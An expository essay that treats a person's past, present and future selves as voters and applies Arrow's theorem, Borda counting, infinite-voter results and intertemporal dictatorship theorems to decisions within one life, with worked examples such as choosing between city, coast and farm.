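# Treating a person's successive selves as voters: social choice theory within one life

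## A life as a series of selves with rankings of their own

A person's preferences change over a lifetime, so a decision that suits them now may conflict with what they wanted earlier or will want later. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives the case of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to send 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. If he opts in, he cannot opt out later. He understands the scheme and wants to opt in today, but he knows that by retirement his values will have shifted and he will want the money to go to his children instead.

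Fernando could go by what he wants now, since he is the one choosing. The same rule seems right for Blandine, another of Pettigrew's examples. She wanted for years to play in a band, but has lost the wish completely by the day she receives both an invitation to join one and an offer to study physics. Most people would probably let the old wish go. They might be less comfortable with Fernando limiting the choices of his older self, who will have to live on the pension.

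One way to handle such conflicts is to use social choice theory, a field shared by economists and philosophers that studies how a group can get from its members' preferences to one ranking or decision. If Fernando's present and retired selves want different things, we can treat them as two voters and see how the theory might apply. Pettigrew proposes roughly this, treating a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves.

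The economist Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, contrasted the individual with the group in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) and again in his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). In the 1950 paper, he observed that a dictatorship, or a society under one religious code, can choose as consistently as any individual can, because only one will is at work. Voting and markets combine many wills. "Can such consistency be attributed to collective modes of choice", he asked. His answer was a theorem that no way of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. He treated the individual as a chooser with one coherent will, but over forty years a person's successive selves may bring as many wills to a decision as a small committee does.

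### Selves, orderings, profiles and rules

A *time-slice*, or *self*, is a person at one time, with the preferences they hold then. Each self has an *ordering* of the options, which satisfies Arrow's two axioms, completeness and transitivity. The notation $x\,R\,y$ means "x is at least as good as y". Completeness requires that, for any two options x and y, $x\,R\,y$ or $y\,R\,x$. If both hold, the self is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if $x\,R\,y$ and $y\,R\,z$, then $x\,R\,z$. A self strictly prefers x to y when $y\,R\,x$ fails.

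Take one person at 20, 40 and 60, and three places to live.

| | At 20 | At 40 | At 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | city | coast | farm |
| Second choice | coast | farm | city |
| Third choice | farm | city | coast |

Each place is ranked first by one self, second by another and last by the third, so majority voting among the three selves produces a cycle in which every place loses to one of the others.

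A *profile* is a list giving one ordering for each self in a life. The three columns are one profile, $\langle R_{20}, R_{40}, R_{60}\rangle$. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns every admissible profile into one ranking or choice for the whole person. There are 13 ways to order three places if ties are allowed, so three selves can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. The rule must give a result for every profile not excluded in advance.

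Even though a person lives only one life, there are reasons to want a rule that works for every possible combination of their selves' rankings. Arrow's reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), was that people look for a procedure before they know what the preferences will be. This applies to a twenty-year-old, who can only guess at their later selves' rankings, but less to a sixty-year-old, who already has them all. The economist Serge Kolm gave another reason, which is that preferences people might have had bear on whether a rule is justified. Anyone who suspects an error in the rankings will also want to see what the rule does with slightly different ones. For example, a sixty-year-old could plausibly misremember what they wanted at twenty.

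The table records only the order of each self's preferences. The twenty-year-old might prefer the city to the coast strongly or only slightly. Arrow excluded strength of preference because he thought that comparing it between people made no sense. Whether it can be compared more easily between one person's selves is a separate question. Pettigrew's own theory depends on such comparisons being possible, because it averages the selves' strengths of preference.

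### New information and passing impulses

A person's choices can change without a change of preference in the sense needed to treat their successive selves as voters. Suppose someone values life in the city at 10 if they stay healthy there and at 0 if the air makes them ill, and values life on the farm at 6 either way. If they put the chance of illness at 20%, the city is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to them, so they choose it. They then read a medical report and raise their estimate to 50%. The city is now worth 5, so they choose the farm, though they value each outcome as before. Suppose instead that they never read the report and their estimate stays at 20%, but they come to care less for city life and value it at 7 in good health. The city is then worth 5.6, and they again choose the farm, so someone who saw only their choices could not tell the two cases apart.

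The calculation follows expected utility theory, which Pettigrew uses throughout. The worth of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the person thinks it is, given the act. New evidence changes the likelihoods, and new experience may change the values. When two selves disagree about likelihoods, both can be given the later self's evidence, which usually includes the earlier self's. If they then agree, no vote is needed. A disagreement about values remains even when both selves have all the facts.

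Someone who thinks there are correct values will say that a change of values can also be a kind of learning, in which case the better-informed self should win there too. Pettigrew judges that view implausibly strong. Applying the distinction to real cases will also often involve some guesswork. Pettigrew describes friends who became parents and came to value time with their child above time with their friends, without liking the friends any less. He counts this as a change in values, and it probably is one, but the new parents also learned a good deal about what having a child is like.

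Passing impulses raise a different problem. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes deciding to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes' time, then changing his mind when the moment comes. He attributes such reversals to caring less about events the further off they are, with concern falling fastest over the near future. In March, a person prefers a greater reward in June to a lesser one in May, but by the end of April the same person prefers the lesser one. The person's ideals and tastes are the same, but May is closer, and the same reversal could happen to that person at any age.

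Under a strict reading of the definition, the man with his hand on the plaster is a self with his own ranking, and so has a vote. The table leaves out such selves and lists only preferences that last for years. That line is hard to draw. In Parfit's other example, a person plans to spend the first half of a career in a tedious post that leads to the top, then reverses the decision five years later, when the career is about to start. The reversal might be an impulse or a considered change of mind.

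The number of selves a life is divided into affects each ranking's share of the votes, even when no impulses are involved. Suppose the person in the table holds the first ranking from age 20 to 39, holds the second from 40 to 59, and adopts the third at 60. If we count one self for every twenty years, each ranking has one vote. Counting one for every year instead gives the first two rankings twenty votes each and the third only one. The sixty-year-old's share of the votes falls from a third to one in forty-one, although the life is the same.

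### Motives at one time

The phrase "divided self" can also describe a division at a single moment, as when Goethe's Faust complains of two souls in one breast. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause (1986) took Faust as their emblem in "Goethe's Faust, Arrow's Possibility Theorem and the Individual Decision-Taker", a chapter in a collection on the multiple self edited by Jon Elster. In *Faustian Agents*, a blog post on Krause's later work, Vienneau (2010) describes such a person as someone who ranks outcomes along several dimensions that have no common measure and therefore, by Arrow's theorem, cannot in general combine these rankings into one.

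Kenneth May had used a similar idea in 1954. Experimenters had found that people asked about options two at a time often preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, May explained this by supposing that people choose whichever option is better on more criteria, so that the criteria act as voters within one person. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, applies the theorem to engineering and to the choice between scientific theories, where criteria such as accuracy and simplicity replace voters. One of his examples compares four designs, each more powerful than the last, by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. Without the third design, the three criteria rank the remaining designs in exactly the same pattern as city, coast and farm in the table above.

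The same arrangement of rankings can therefore come from three criteria on one afternoon or from three selves over forty years, but the two cases differ in which rankings a rule can reasonably be required to handle. The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying Arrow's theorem to moral values, arguing that a value, unlike a person, can rank given options in only one way. The criterion of lightness, for example, always puts the lighter design first, so it makes little sense to require a rule to handle any other ranking from it. The requirement is more natural for selves, since the forty-year-old in the table could well have preferred the farm. It may still be too strong, because someone at forty-one mostly agrees with the person they were at forty, and many logically possible profiles don't match any actual life.

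A person can also compare criteria in a single deliberation, setting the noise of a city against the work it offers. Successive selves can't deliberate together, so the self present at the time makes the choice, and the twenty-year-old cannot hear the sixty-year-old's complaint. Elections give every voter the same say, whereas Gaertner, citing Maarten Franssen's work, reports that design criteria would rarely be equally important. It isn't obvious whether a life is more like an election or a design problem in this respect.

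Each of a person's selves has several motives, so conflict within a self can add to the conflict between selves. Each column of the table assumes that the person at that age has already settled every conflict between work, quiet, money and family and arrived at a ranking. If May was right about how people choose, the forty-year-old's preferences may run in a circle instead. Kavka (1991) raised this kind of worry in the title of *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* He was questioning the common view that individual choice is the easy half of the theory, because a person's choices accurately reflect underlying preferences and, if they are consistent enough, amount to maximising a single quantity. Arrow's framework assumes something close to this about every voter.

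### What the move to time-slices takes for granted

The best-known results are about groups of people. The Marquis de Condorcet published the circular majority in 1785 for voters, and Arrow proved his theorem for members of a society. May, and later Steedman and Krause, applied Arrow's theorem to criteria and motives within one person. None of this work was originally about time-slices, but the mathematics applies to any list of orderings, whoever or whatever does the ranking. A proof about three voters is therefore also a proof about the three columns of the table. The remaining question is whether a life supplies lists of the right kind.

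Arrow's question arises only once the people and the options are fixed, but in a life the people may depend on the choice. Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who is deciding between police training and a job in conservation. She expects that the police would teach her to value conformity more than she does now, so which later self gets a vote on her career depends on which career she takes. Pettigrew starts from the standard case, with one fixed group, and then allows for several possible groups that share the same past and present selves but have different future ones. The running example stays with the standard case by supposing that the person will want the coast at forty whether they have spent the previous twenty years in the city or on a farm. This is a real restriction, because many people grow fond of wherever they have been living.

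Every self must also rank the same options, which is hard to arrange. If "city" means living in the city from now on, a twenty-year-old self who prefers the city and a sixty-year-old self who prefers a farm do not conflict, because the person can live in the city while young and move to a farm later. They disagree only if the options cover the same years for every self, as when "city" means living in the city from twenty until death, but then the sixty-year-old is ranking forty years that have already passed.

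A case from Parfit suggests that people have preferences about the past. A patient wakes in a hospital that gives patients a drug after surgery to make them forget it. He doesn't know whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, in agony throughout, or will have a one-hour operation later today that will be just as painful while it lasts. He hopes very much that he had the ten-hour operation yesterday. This ranking seems to depend on the date. A week earlier, when either operation would still have been in the future, the same patient would presumably have hoped for the one-hour operation. The two possible histories are the same, and his character need not have changed. Anyone who wants a profile to record changes in values will have to decide how to treat disagreements that come only from ranking the same histories at different times.

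Parfit also resists letting past wishes count in the present. If reason required equal concern for everything a person ever wants, he argues, people would now have to try to fulfil some desires they have lost and will never have again, which he finds implausible. On his view, Blandine need not give any weight to her former wish to be a musician. This is an argument against giving her earlier self a vote, but that self's ranking can still be recorded as a fact about her.

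### Selves that are not separate persons

Parfit did more than anyone to make the comparison between times and persons respectable. He used it against the theory that it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself over one's whole life. Under that theory, people may favour themselves over others but may not favour the present over the future. Parfit asked what justifies the difference. "I" picks out one person among many just as "now" picks out one time among many, and if a reason can have force for only one person, it is hard to see why it could not have force for that person only at one time. He added that the analogy "holds only at a formal level", since times do not resemble people. The analogy also does not directly imply a vote among selves. Parfit used it to defend the view that reasons may depend on what a person wants at the time of acting, which would give the person's past and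 future selves no vote.

He was just as guarded about the phrase "successive selves", a theme he had already taken up in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). When someone's character or ideals have changed a great deal, he suggested, it can be natural to say that an earlier self did this or that, and the speaker may choose where to draw the boundary. He warned against taking this too literally and compared it with how historians divide a nation's past into Anglo-Saxon, Medieval and Tudor England, which are periods in the history of one nation. The phrase works badly for slow, smooth change, which offers no natural place for a boundary.

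The voting analogy requires even less than this, only a person who ranks the same options differently at different times and a list of those rankings. Someone who believes in a single immortal soul can draw up the table for city, coast and farm just as well as someone who thinks the self is a fiction. The difference between selves and persons does matter in the arguments for particular rules. It is unfair for one citizen to get their way every time partly because the others are different people, each with only their own life to lead. The selves at 20, 40 and 60 share a life, so a ban on letting one of them always decide needs some other defence.

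## Proofs about rankings: Arrow's conditions within one life

Arrow's theorem applies to any life with a finite number of selves, numbered 1 to n, and at least three options. We write R for the relation that an aggregation rule derives from a profile $\langle R_1, \dots, R_n\rangle$, $x\,P_i\,y$ when self i strictly prefers x to y, and $x\,P\,y$ when the aggregate ranks x strictly above y. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the rule has to meet five conditions:

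- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of orderings.
- Ordering: the result is always complete and transitive, so it never runs in a circle.
- Pareto: if $x\,P_i\,y$ for every self i, then $x\,P\,y$.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every self ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the aggregate also ranks x and y the same way in both.
- No dictator: there is no self d such that, for every pair of options and in every profile, $x\,P_d\,y$ guarantees $x\,P\,y$.

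Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five.

Arrow's theorem requires at least three options. With two options and at least two selves, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions. Grossi (2021) proves a stronger result, due to Kenneth May, in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*: with two options and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only rule that always picks a single winner, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never makes an option lose because it has gained support. Fernando's choice between charity and his children has two options, so Arrow's theorem does not apply. It would apply if the scheme also let him divide the money.

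### Why a deciding group shrinks to one self

A group of selves is *decisive* for x over y if the aggregate ranks x above y whenever all the group's members do, whatever the other selves prefer. The Pareto condition makes the group of all selves decisive for every pair. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) sets out the rest of the proof as two lemmas. The first shows that a group decisive for one pair of options is decisive for all pairs, and the second shows that a decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group.

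Suppose that in some profile all the members of a group prefer the city to the coast, all the other selves prefer the coast, and the aggregate ranks the city above the coast. By independence, the aggregate does the same in every profile with that split. Now take any profile in which the members prefer the city to the farm, however the others rank those two. Independence lets us move the coast up or down in anyone's ranking without changing how the aggregate ranks the city and the farm, so we can put the coast between those two for the members and at the top for everyone else.

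The members now prefer the city to the coast and all the other selves prefer the coast, so the aggregate ranks the city above the coast. Every self prefers the coast to the farm, so by Pareto the aggregate does too. By transitivity, the aggregate ranks the city above the farm. We fixed only the members' preferences between city and farm, so the group is decisive for city over farm.

A similar move makes the group decisive for farm over coast. This time the members rank the city between the farm and the coast, and everyone else ranks it last. Repeating the two moves with other pairs makes the group decisive for all six ordered pairs of places, and the same moves work when there are more than three options.

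A decisive group with two members, say the selves at 20 and 40, can be shrunk to one using the rankings in the earlier table. The twenty-year-old ranks city, coast, farm, the forty-year-old ranks coast, farm, city, and the sixty-year-old ranks farm, city, coast. Both members of the group prefer the coast to the farm, so the aggregate ranks the coast above the farm. If the aggregate also ranks the city above the farm, it matches only the twenty-year-old's preference, because the other two prefer the farm. If it doesn't, the farm is at least level with the city, so the coast ranks above the city, which only the forty-year-old prefers. Either way, the aggregate matches one self's preference on one pair against everyone else's. By the spreading argument, that self is decisive for every pair.

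We can shrink a larger group in the same way, by dividing it in two and giving one part the first ranking, the other part the second, and everyone outside the group the third. If we start with the group of all selves and repeat this step, we eventually reach a single self, who is a dictator.

The proof shows that the five conditions conflict, but not which one to drop, and deciding that for a life takes arguments about lives. Any four of the conditions can hold together. A rule that declares every pair a tie violates only Pareto, majority voting among three selves violates only the ordering condition, and letting the forty-year-old decide everything violates only the ban on dictators. Philosophers of science who applied the theorem to criteria for choosing theories have responded to it in different ways. In Gaertner's survey, Marcel Weber would accept a dictator, Michael Morreau rejects unrestricted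 domain, Davide Rizza wants to use the information that independence excludes, and Samir Okasha would go beyond rankings.

The case for the ordering condition looks stronger for a person than for a society. James Buchanan complained in 1954 that Arrow had transferred a property of individual choice to collective choice, but here the result is supposed to guide an individual. Without an ordering, a person's choice can depend on the sequence in which they compare the options. In the running example, a majority of selves prefers the city to the coast, the coast to the farm and the farm to the city. Someone who compares city with coast and coast with farm, and then compares the two winners, chooses the city. If they start with city against farm and coast against farm instead, they choose the coast.

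Charles Plott showed that a requirement slightly weaker than a full ordering prevents this, since only strict preference, not indifference, has to be transitive. Weakening the requirement helps little, because Allan Gibbard proved that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, it leads to an oligarchy, a group of selves who prevail whenever they all agree and who can each block any result they oppose. Of the remaining conditions, Pareto is hard to fault when all the selves agree for the same reasons. Whether one self may decide everything is a separate ethical question.

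### Only one history

Unrestricted domain is the obvious condition to question, because a person has only one history of preferences. One reason to require a rule to handle other possible histories is that a young person doesn't know their later rankings. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, adds that the same procedure has to serve different people, whose profiles will differ. Arrow already knew that the proof needs less than the full condition. A typical proof requires only that the selves could hold any rankings of some three options.

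Even that may be too much to assume about one life. When the decisive group is down to the selves at 40 and 41, the shrinking step requires a profile in which one ranks city above coast above farm and the other ranks coast above farm above city. If nobody's preferences can change that much in a year, no such profile arises and the proof can't continue, which leaves open whether a good rule exists.

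The economist Ian Little made a more basic objection in 1952. If tastes change, he wrote, we may expect a new ordering, but we do not require it to bear any particular relation to the old one. Applied to a life, this means that what someone should do, given the preferences they have actually had, need not match what they should have done after a quite different history. Independence requires verdicts to match across histories, so it places no constraint on a single profile considered alone.

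The problem remains even with a single profile. In 1976 Robert Parks and, separately, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng proved impossibility theorems for that case. They replaced independence with *neutrality*, which requires that if the selves divide over x and y exactly as they divide over w and z, the aggregate ranks x against y as it ranks w against z.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Feldman and Serrano, 2008) gives a proof for two people, which we can apply to the running example by leaving out the self at 40. The selves at 20 and 60 both prefer the city to the coast, but they disagree on how the farm compares with each. If the rule sides with one self on any disputed pair, neutrality requires it to side with that self on every disputed pair. Pareto requires the rule to follow both selves where they agree, so the self it sides with is a dictator. To avoid a dictator, the rule must call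 every disputed pair a tie. The farm then ties with both the city and the coast, while the city ranks above the coast, and no ordering can satisfy all three.

With three or more selves, the argument needs stronger assumptions. Feldman and Serrano add to neutrality a requirement that extra support never harms an option, and they assume a more varied profile. Their example with three people and four options shows that, without that variety, majority voting can meet all the other conditions. So appealing to one's actual history avoids the impossibility result only for people whose selves disagree in limited ways or who are willing to reject neutrality.

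Paul Samuelson thought everyone should reject neutrality. He imagined 100 chocolates to share between two people who would each like to eat them all. Most of us would take one chocolate from a person who had all 100 and give it to the other. But that sides with the second person on one pair of allocations they disagree about, so neutrality commits us to siding with the second person on every such pair, and therefore to giving them everything. The same applies to two selves who compete for one stock of savings. If a neutral rule moves a little money from a self who has all of it to a self who has none, it must also move the rest.

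Feldman and Serrano reply that we could call every division a tie, and that neutrality is hard to dismiss because majority voting and all other procedures that count preferences without weighing their strength satisfy it. Calling every division a tie seems hard to accept when one self would be destitute. Arrow did not have to assume neutrality. *Graph Aggregation* (2016) explains that the demand for transitive results already enforces it in his setting, as the spreading argument showed. Someone with just one profile has to assume neutrality outright, and can more easily reject it.

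Binder reports Susan Hurley's argument that, for moral values, Arrow's conditions conflict with *supervenience*, the principle that two options cannot differ in value unless they differ in some other way too. Her argument extends to the single-profile theorems, because what a consideration contributes to overall value may depend on the particular case. For example, kindness might matter more than honesty in a remark about a birthday present, and honesty more than kindness in a medical diagnosis. Honesty favours speaking frankly in both cases and kindness opposes it, so neutrality would require the same verdict in both.

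Likewise, the twenty-year-old self's preference might deserve to prevail on what to study and the sixty-year-old's on where to retire. Whether this is a good reply depends on what we think an aggregate is for. If facts about the options count in their own right, neutrality is unreasonable. If only the selves' preferences count, it is hard to justify treating two pairs of options differently when the selves divide over them in the same way. The exception is that one self might care more about one pair than about the other, but rankings omit that information.

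The "dictator" in these theorems can also be fairly harmless. When there is only one profile, anyone who happens to be on the winning side every time counts as a dictator. Feldman and Serrano point out that if all the selves have identical preferences, every one of them is a dictator by definition. Something similar can happen with many profiles if we restrict which ones are possible. Suppose a person with three selves, at 20, 40 and 60, never changes their mind about any two places more than once. The forty-year-old then agrees with at least one of the others on every pair, so majority voting always gives the forty-year-old's ranking. That self meets Arrow's definition of a dictator, although the procedure counts all three votes equally.

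### Selves with gaps in their rankings

Arrow's framework requires every self to rank every pair of options, but a twenty-year-old may have no view about care homes. Binder drops this requirement. The proofs concern a person with several identities at one time, but they apply equally to successive selves.

Binder starts with two weak conditions. For each pair of options, there must be some part of the person whose view decides the matter when no other part has a view, and adding support for a result must never undo it. If the overall preference must also be transitive for every possible profile, then a single part imposes its preferences on the whole person. Where that part has no view, the person has none either, even if all the other parts agree.

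Sharing power more equally makes things worse, because the ranking can become circular. Suppose a part gets its way on any pair of options about which it alone has a view. The twenty-year-old prefers the city to the coast and the farm to the village, the sixty-year-old prefers the coast to the farm and the village to the city, and neither has any other views. They never disagree about a pair, yet under this rule the city beats the coast, the coast beats the farm, the farm beats the village and the village beats the city. Binder proves that with four or more options, every rule that shares power this way produces such a circle in at least one profile.

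Binder avoids the impossibility by allowing only profiles in which, whenever one part prefers x to y and some part prefers y to z, some part also prefers x to z. Under that restriction, a cautious rule that ranks x above y if at least one part prefers x and no part prefers y always gives a transitive result, and no single part imposes its preferences on the rest.

The three selves in the running example satisfy Binder's restriction, since for any two places, some self prefers the first and another prefers the second. But for the same reason, the cautious rule ranks no place above any other. It avoids contradiction by leaving options unranked wherever the selves disagree, which is usually where a person needs advice.

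### What the other options reveal

Pettigrew gives up Arrow's independence condition. In his example, two people are each choosing among five careers and expect their values to change over the next two years. Each has a present self and two equally likely future selves, A and B.

| | First person now | Future A | Future B | Second person now | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | police | librarian | librarian | police | librarian | actor |
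| Second | librarian | police | ranger | carpenter | actor | carpenter |
| Third | carpenter | actor | police | ranger | police | ranger |
| Fourth | actor | carpenter | carpenter | actor | carpenter | librarian |
| Fifth | ranger | ranger | actor | librarian | ranger | police |

Both present selves prefer police officer to librarian, and all four future selves prefer librarian. Independence therefore requires the aggregate to rank these two careers the same way for both people.

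Pettigrew compares this with the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With five options, a self's first choice gets five points, its second choice four, and so on down to one. As each person will have only one of the two possible futures, Pettigrew averages the points from the present self and future A, does the same for the present self and future B, and takes the mean of the two averages. For the first person, this gives

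$$\text{police officer: } \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5+4}{2}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5+3}{2}=4.25, \qquad \text{librarian: } \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{4+5}{2}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{4+5}{2}=4.5.$$

For the second person, it gives

$$\text{police officer: } \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5+3}{2}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{5+1}{2}=3.5, \qquad \text{librarian: } \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1+5}{2}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1+2}{2}=2.25.$$

So the first person should prefer to be a librarian and the second a police officer.

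The difference comes mostly from the present selves. The first person's present self ranks librarian immediately below police officer, while the second person's puts three other careers between them. We can reasonably guess that the second person would mind working in a library more than the first would. Pettigrew thinks that the aggregate ranking of two careers should depend only on the selves' attitudes to those two, but that the positions of the other careers are evidence of how strong those attitudes are.

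Arrow later defended independence by arguing that we cannot observe preferences about unavailable options. But both people could become a carpenter, ranger or actor, so his argument gives no reason to ignore those careers. A common complaint about Borda counting is that voters gain by misreporting their rankings, which also does not apply if we use the selves' true rankings.

However, the number of places between two careers in a self's ranking is weak evidence of how strongly that self prefers one to the other. Pettigrew imagines one self who values police work enormously and the other four careers hardly at all, and another who values all five enormously and almost equally. If the first self ranks librarian second and the other ranks it last, the Borda count treats the first as nearly indifferent between police work and librarianship and the other as caring a great deal, which is the wrong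 way round.

Borda scores also depend on which options we list. In the running example, city, coast and farm tie with six points each. Now add a second farm, which every self ranks immediately below the first. With four options, a first choice gets four points. The original farm gets nine points, the coast eight, the city seven and the second farm six. The original farm now wins, though no self has changed its mind about the first three options. A person could help a farm win just by considering more farms.

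With only two options, no others can be ranked between them. Pettigrew describes two groups of three voters choosing between options a and b. In the first group, the voters value a at 10, 4 and 7 and b at 1, 5 and 3. In the second, they value a at 5, 1 and 6 and b at 4, 10 and 4. Both groups have the same rankings, with two voters preferring a and one preferring b, but the average values favour a by 7 to 3 in the first group and b by 6 to 4 in the second. A rule that uses only rankings must treat the two groups alike, so Pettigrew prefers to average the values themselves whenever we have them. His averages satisfy their own independence condition, because an act's value for the whole person depends only on the value each self gives that act.

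### Infinitely many moments

Arrow's proof works by repeatedly shrinking a decisive group of voters, and if the group is finite, this eventually leaves one member, the dictator. But if time is continuous and each moment counts as a self, a life contains infinitely many selves and the shrinking need not end. Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that some rules meet all of Arrow's conditions when there are infinitely many voters.

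Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann explained how such rules work, and Eastaugh (2023) sets out and extends their analysis in *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*. Under Arrow's other conditions, the decisive groups always form an *ultrafilter*. This means that adding members to a decisive group leaves it decisive, the members that two decisive groups share also form a decisive group, and whenever we divide all the selves into two groups, exactly one of the two is decisive. In a finite life, some single self must then be decisive, which is Arrow's theorem again, but an infinite life may have no single decisive self.

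A group of moments is decisive if the rest of the life has no say whenever all the moments in the group agree. However we divide a decisive group in two, one of the halves is also decisive. So in a life of eighty years, either the first forty years or the last forty are decisive. If we keep halving the decisive period, it is about four weeks long after ten halvings in all, and less than a second long after thirty-two. No single moment is a dictator, but power is concentrated around one. *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) studies such arrangements under the name "invisible dictatorships".

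For an ordinary person, this would be hard to distinguish from a real dictatorship. Most people's rankings stay the same for at least a few minutes at a time, so the rule would adopt either every strict preference the person held immediately before some fixed instant or every one they held immediately after it. The instant would be the same whatever the person's history. Dividing a life more finely therefore technically satisfies Arrow's ban on dictators without giving the selves of other years any more influence.

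Such a rule would also be hard to put into practice. Proving that one exists requires some form of the axiom of choice, which states that certain sets exist without giving a way to construct them. Weaker assumptions are enough if the selves are countably infinite, such as the days of an endless life, but the rules are still not computable in general. Eastaugh describes an infinite society that a computer can specify completely, but in which any non-dictatorial rule meeting Arrow's other conditions would contain enough information to solve the halting problem (determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no computer can do.

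## Proofs about rankings: letting one self decide

A rule that copies one self's ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. Suppose the rule adopts the ranking of self d, so that $R = R_d$ in every profile. Every profile contains a ranking for d, so the rule always gives a result, and that result is an ordering because $R_d$ is one. If every self strictly prefers x to y, then d does too, so Pareto holds. If each self ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, then d ranks them the same way in both, so independence holds.

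Three familiar policies take this form once we fix the date of the decision. A person can do what they want now, stick to what they wanted first, or do what they will approve of at the end. In the running example, suppose each self ranks city, coast and farm in the same order for whatever years remain. The three policies then give these answers to the question of where to live from now on:

| | Decision at 20 | Decision at 40 | Decision at 60 |
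|---|---|---|---|
| The first self decides | city | city | city |
| The final self decides | farm | farm | farm |
| The present self decides | city | coast | farm |

Copying the ruling self's ranking is awkward when that self is indifferent between two places, because they tie even if all the other selves prefer the same one. A person can avoid this by consulting the other selves in a fixed order whenever the ruling self has no preference. The ruling self is still a dictator, since its strict preferences always win.

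### Plans made and undone

The first two rows of the table each have one dictator. In the third row, each date has its own dictator, so the person buys a home in the city at 20, meaning to stay, then sells it at 40 to buy one on the coast, and sells that at 60 to buy a farm.

Each of these decisions meets the Pareto condition when the person makes it, but the resulting life may not. If the sixty-year-old values the farm at 10, the city at 8 and the coast at 4, and each move subtracts 3, then someone who has already left the city for the coast gains by moving to the farm, which is worth 10 − 6 = 4, while staying is worth 4 − 3 = 1. But never leaving the city would have been worth 8. The other two selves could easily agree that a whole life in the city is better than one with two moves. Every self would then rank the person's life below another one the person could have had.

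Lenman's *Reasons without Humans* (2017) gives a political version, adapted from Parfit. A Russian nobleman donates to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative causes in old age. The gifts cancel out, so he might as well have kept the money.

A person may fail to carry out a plan even when their character stays the same. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by only a tenth. Playing forever is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, and working forever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3. Playing today and working from tomorrow is worth even more, 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2, so the person plans to do that. The next day the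 calculation is the same, so they play again, and they end up playing forever.

Making one self the dictator removes these reversals. If the ranking held at 20 determines the choice at every age, the person stays in the city. The final self's ranking works just as well, provided the person can predict it. They may still change plans if their prediction changes, but that is a response to new information.

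The present self can also become a permanent ruler by making a binding commitment. Fernando can do this through his pension scheme, because opting in settles what his retired self can do with a tenth of the pension. A twenty-year-old who could sign a contract to live in the city for life might well do so, and the later selves would never get to choose. Each self's power under present-self rule therefore depends partly on which contracts are available.

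### Time consistency and rule by the first period

A plan is *time-consistent* if the person still prefers it when the later date arrives, having learned nothing new. Pitis writes that time consistency, together with some mild conditions, makes the first period a dictator. The result comes from *On the foundations of intertemporal choice* (Ferejohn and Page, 1978), which considers an endless sequence of generations, but the mathematics is the same for an endless sequence of selves.

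Bossert and Suzumura (2010), in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice*, state Ferejohn and Page's theorem precisely. Each self ranks the options, which are whole streams listing what happens in period 1, period 2 and so on. The crucial condition is *stationarity*. If two streams have the same first period, deleting that period and moving the rest one period earlier must not change how the two are ranked. Ferejohn and Page proved that if a rule meets this condition as well as unrestricted domain, ordering, Pareto and independence, the first self is a dictator. The dictator has to be the first self because stationarity lets us delete an early period and keep the later ones, but not the reverse. Discounting at a constant rate satisfies stationarity, and Ferejohn and Page concluded that discounting fails a test of fairness.

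They left open whether any rule meets all the conditions. Packel showed in 1980 that none does, and Bossert and Suzumura give a short proof that we can put in terms of city and farm. Suppose odd-numbered selves want to spend their own period on the farm and even-numbered selves want to spend theirs in the city. Nobody cares about any other period, except that the first self uses the third period to break ties. Now compare three endless lives:

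- A: city, farm, city, farm, city, …
- B: farm, city, farm, city, farm, …
- C: city, city, farm, city, farm, …

Life A puts every self in the wrong place. Life C also begins in the city, but it puts every later self in the right place, and the first self prefers it to A because of the third period. By Pareto, C ranks above A. Deleting the first period, which the two lives share, turns C into A and A into B, so by stationarity A ranks above B. But B puts every self in the right place, so by Pareto B ranks above A, a contradiction. Even copying the first self's ranking fails here, because that ranking is not stationary.

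Bossert and Suzumura think stationarity is too strong, because it still counts the first self's ranking after we delete that self's period. They propose deleting the ranking along with the period. They also assume that each self cares only about its own period, and that the aggregate is indifferent whenever every self is. Only one rule satisfies these conditions together with Pareto and independence. Under this rule, which they call the *chronological dictatorship*, the first self decides, the second decides if the first is indifferent, and so on.

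When selves are self-centred in this way, later ones do not overturn earlier plans. The first self has no wishes about the second period, so letting each present self decide gives the same result as the chronological dictatorship. The reversals in the running example arise because the twenty-year-old has views about where to live at 60. But a self-centred self could make terrible decisions for the others. If the first self slightly prefers to spend all the savings, it can do so, however poor that leaves later selves.

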